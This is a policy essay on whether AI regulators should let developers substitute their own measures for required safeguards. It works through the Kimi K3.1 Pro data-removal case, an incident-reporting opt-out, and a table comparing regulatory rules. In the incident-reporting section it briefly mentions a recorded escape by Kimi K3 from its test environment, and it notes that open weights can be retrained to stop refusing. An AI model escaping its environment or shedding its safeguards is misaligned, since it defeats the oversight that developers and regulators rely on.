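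Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Before publishing the weights, it removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the compiled program. It had three attempts to take control of the program. The version without the cuts succeeded in 90.5 percent of tasks, the released model in 81 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, in 33.3 percent.

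Data removal therefore prevented about a tenth of the successful attacks (9.5 of 90.5 percentage points). A safeguard applied when the model is used would have matched this by blocking one attack in ten at random. Blocking half of them would have left a success rate of about 45 percent, compared with 81 percent after data removal. For a model on the developer's own servers, data removal on this scale would be a poor substitute for any reasonably effective safeguard.

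The comparison is harder for a model with open weights, which anyone can download, run without the developer's filters, and retrain to stop refusing requests. The required safeguards might therefore achieve little against a determined attacker. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the missing knowledge, making them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

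Those results may not carry over to Kimi. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data before pretraining, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned before the cuts. Hacking is also hard to separate from skills that developers want to keep, since a model that is good at finding bugs to fix will also be fairly good at finding bugs to exploit. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an easier case, in which removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins without harming their performance on others. Colville concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that removing data slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it as long as general coding keeps improving.

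Kimi seems to have had little other protection. Colville reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the highest hacking scores of any open-weight model and that Kimi refused none of the questions on safety grounds.

Moonshot defends the release on different grounds. It says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. These are serious arguments for release, but they don't show that removing data is equivalent to having safeguards while the model is in use. Companies with closed models can watch for attacks, ban users and tighten safeguards. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that a developer is much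 less able to do this once people have downloaded the weights. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open model that scores 81 than from a closed one that scores 90.

A regulator should have refused this substitution because the model's remaining ability is high, outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the version trained on the full data, and nobody can recall the weights. Moonshot could have combined data removal with other safeguards, so requiring both would not have blocked the better measure. The answer could be different for a danger that depends on specialised knowledge. If a developer showed that data removal left a model with almost no ability to help design a virus, and that outside experts could not cheaply restore that ability, data removal might protect an open model better than refusals would.

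### An opt-out from incident reporting

A regulator would lose information if it let a developer skip incident reports, even if the developer is right that it has strong internal monitoring, that it fixes problems faster than a regulator could, and that reports can reveal weaknesses to attackers. Other developers can also learn from the reports. For instance, the record of Kimi K3's escape gives anyone who runs similar tests a reason to check their own environment for the same kinds of flaws.

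Companies sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of several in 2026, even though no comprehensive U.S. federal rule guarantees public disclosure. China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Voluntary disclosure is uneven, however. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety-test results for only 31. Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have run more tests privately, and the study has no comparable American figure, but it suggests how little outsiders might learn if disclosure were optional.

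The regulator should refuse the opt-out but be flexible about the form of the report. A developer could send a continuous feed of monitoring data instead of a written account, as long as the feed covered the same incidents at least as quickly. The developer could also report a dangerous flaw confidentially and publish the details after fixing it. Either arrangement would preserve the requirement's purpose.

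### Whether to wait for better measurement

Even if these conditions are met, it may be too early to approve any substitutes for safeguards against catastrophes. Suppose the weak variant in the example leaves a risk of 500 instead of 50. Each weak application would then add 0.3 × 470 = 141 to the expected risk, while each honest one would remove 8, so about 95 percent of applicants would have to be honest for the procedure to reduce risk overall. A regulator that can't measure such risks is unlikely to know whether enough of its applicants are honest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also warns that some harms from AI could be irreversible, so there may be no chance to learn from a mistake.

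Few authors explicitly defend a strict bundle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes close, suggesting that regulators could eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches, and that a run should not go ahead unless they are assured that the risks are low. This is strict about the result but allows different ways of achieving it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) is closer to a detailed bundle, since it gives its top mark for safety standards to comprehensive and highly specific ones. But a country could earn that mark and still let developers propose equivalents.

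Other authors worry more about fixing rules too early. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, recommends principles that companies must meet, without prescribing too closely how, and a regulator that can adapt its rules over time. Reed and colleagues argue that the detailed processes in the EU's AI Act encourage box-ticking, and that a requirement that suits credit scoring may be wrong for moderating online content. They think regulators may have to rely on companies to devise their own safeguards.

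The current science gives some support both to allowing selective adoption and to forbidding it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus and note that most AI risk-management standards predate frontier AI and address narrower systems. If the science is too weak to measure the risk of a variant, it is also too weak to measure the risk of the full bundle, and requiring everyone to use the bundle could spread a hidden weakness across the industry. But this uncertainty is also a poor reason to trust each developer's judgement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management, so a newer method is not necessarily better.

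The case for strictness is strongest where a required measure has a long record, as basic computer security does, or where a mistake would be permanent. It is weak for a recently chosen refusal rate. A strict rule is supposed to last only until measurement improves, but it may delay that improvement because developers have less reason to compare safeguards they aren't allowed to use. Laboratory comparisons and limited trials can provide some of the missing evidence.

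### Comparing the three rules

A strict bundle, a bundle with an equivalence procedure and free choice do very differently on these conditions.

| Condition | Strict bundle | Bundle with equivalence procedure | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked requirements move together | Yes, if the drafters saw the links | Yes, if the reviewer sees them | Only if the developer sees to it |
| Core stays in force | Yes | Yes | No |
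| Proof before use | Nobody has to prove the bundle itself | The developer proves equivalence | None |
| Independent judge | Checks only compliance | Judges each variant | None |
| Others can adopt a better measure | After the rule changes | After approval, as a whole | If they hear of it |
| Outdated measures lapse | When the regulator acts | When the assumptions fail | When the developer decides |
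| Mistakes are detectable and reversible | A mistake affects everyone | A trial can limit the damage | Perhaps nobody reports them |

The worked example shows roughly how much these differences matter. Under free choice, both developers use their own variants, which are cheaper than the bundle and carry no penalty. The honest developer leaves a residual risk of 20 and the weak developer leaves 50, so the average per developer depends on the share of honest developers.

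| Share of honest developers | Strict bundle | Equivalence procedure, 30% wrongful approval | Equivalence procedure, 20% wrongful approval | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 30 | 31.8 | 27.6 | 41 |
| 60 percent | 30 | 27.6 | 25.2 | 32 |
| 95 percent | 30 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 21.5 |

With the less accurate regulator, the strict bundle is safest when fewer than 43 percent of developers are honest, free choice is safest when more than about 88 percent are, and the equivalence procedure is safest in between. With the more accurate regulator, the procedure is safer than the strict bundle whatever the share of honest developers, because weak developers don't apply. Free choice is then safest only when more than 91 percent of developers are honest.

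These thresholds depend on invented numbers, and the table leaves out the cost of running the procedure. The estimates for free choice may also be too pessimistic, since lawsuits and customers would restrain some weak developers. But the German banks underestimated risk when doing so saved them capital, which suggests that a regulator shouldn't count on nine in ten developers being honest when safety is expensive and mostly protects other people.

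Reed and colleagues give another reason to prefer an approval procedure, even from an honest developer's point of view. They find that companies hesitate to adopt safeguards whose effectiveness is uncertain when they don't know what the regulator expects. A developer free to choose may therefore stick to familiar measures, but a published approval would let it use the safer measure with some confidence.
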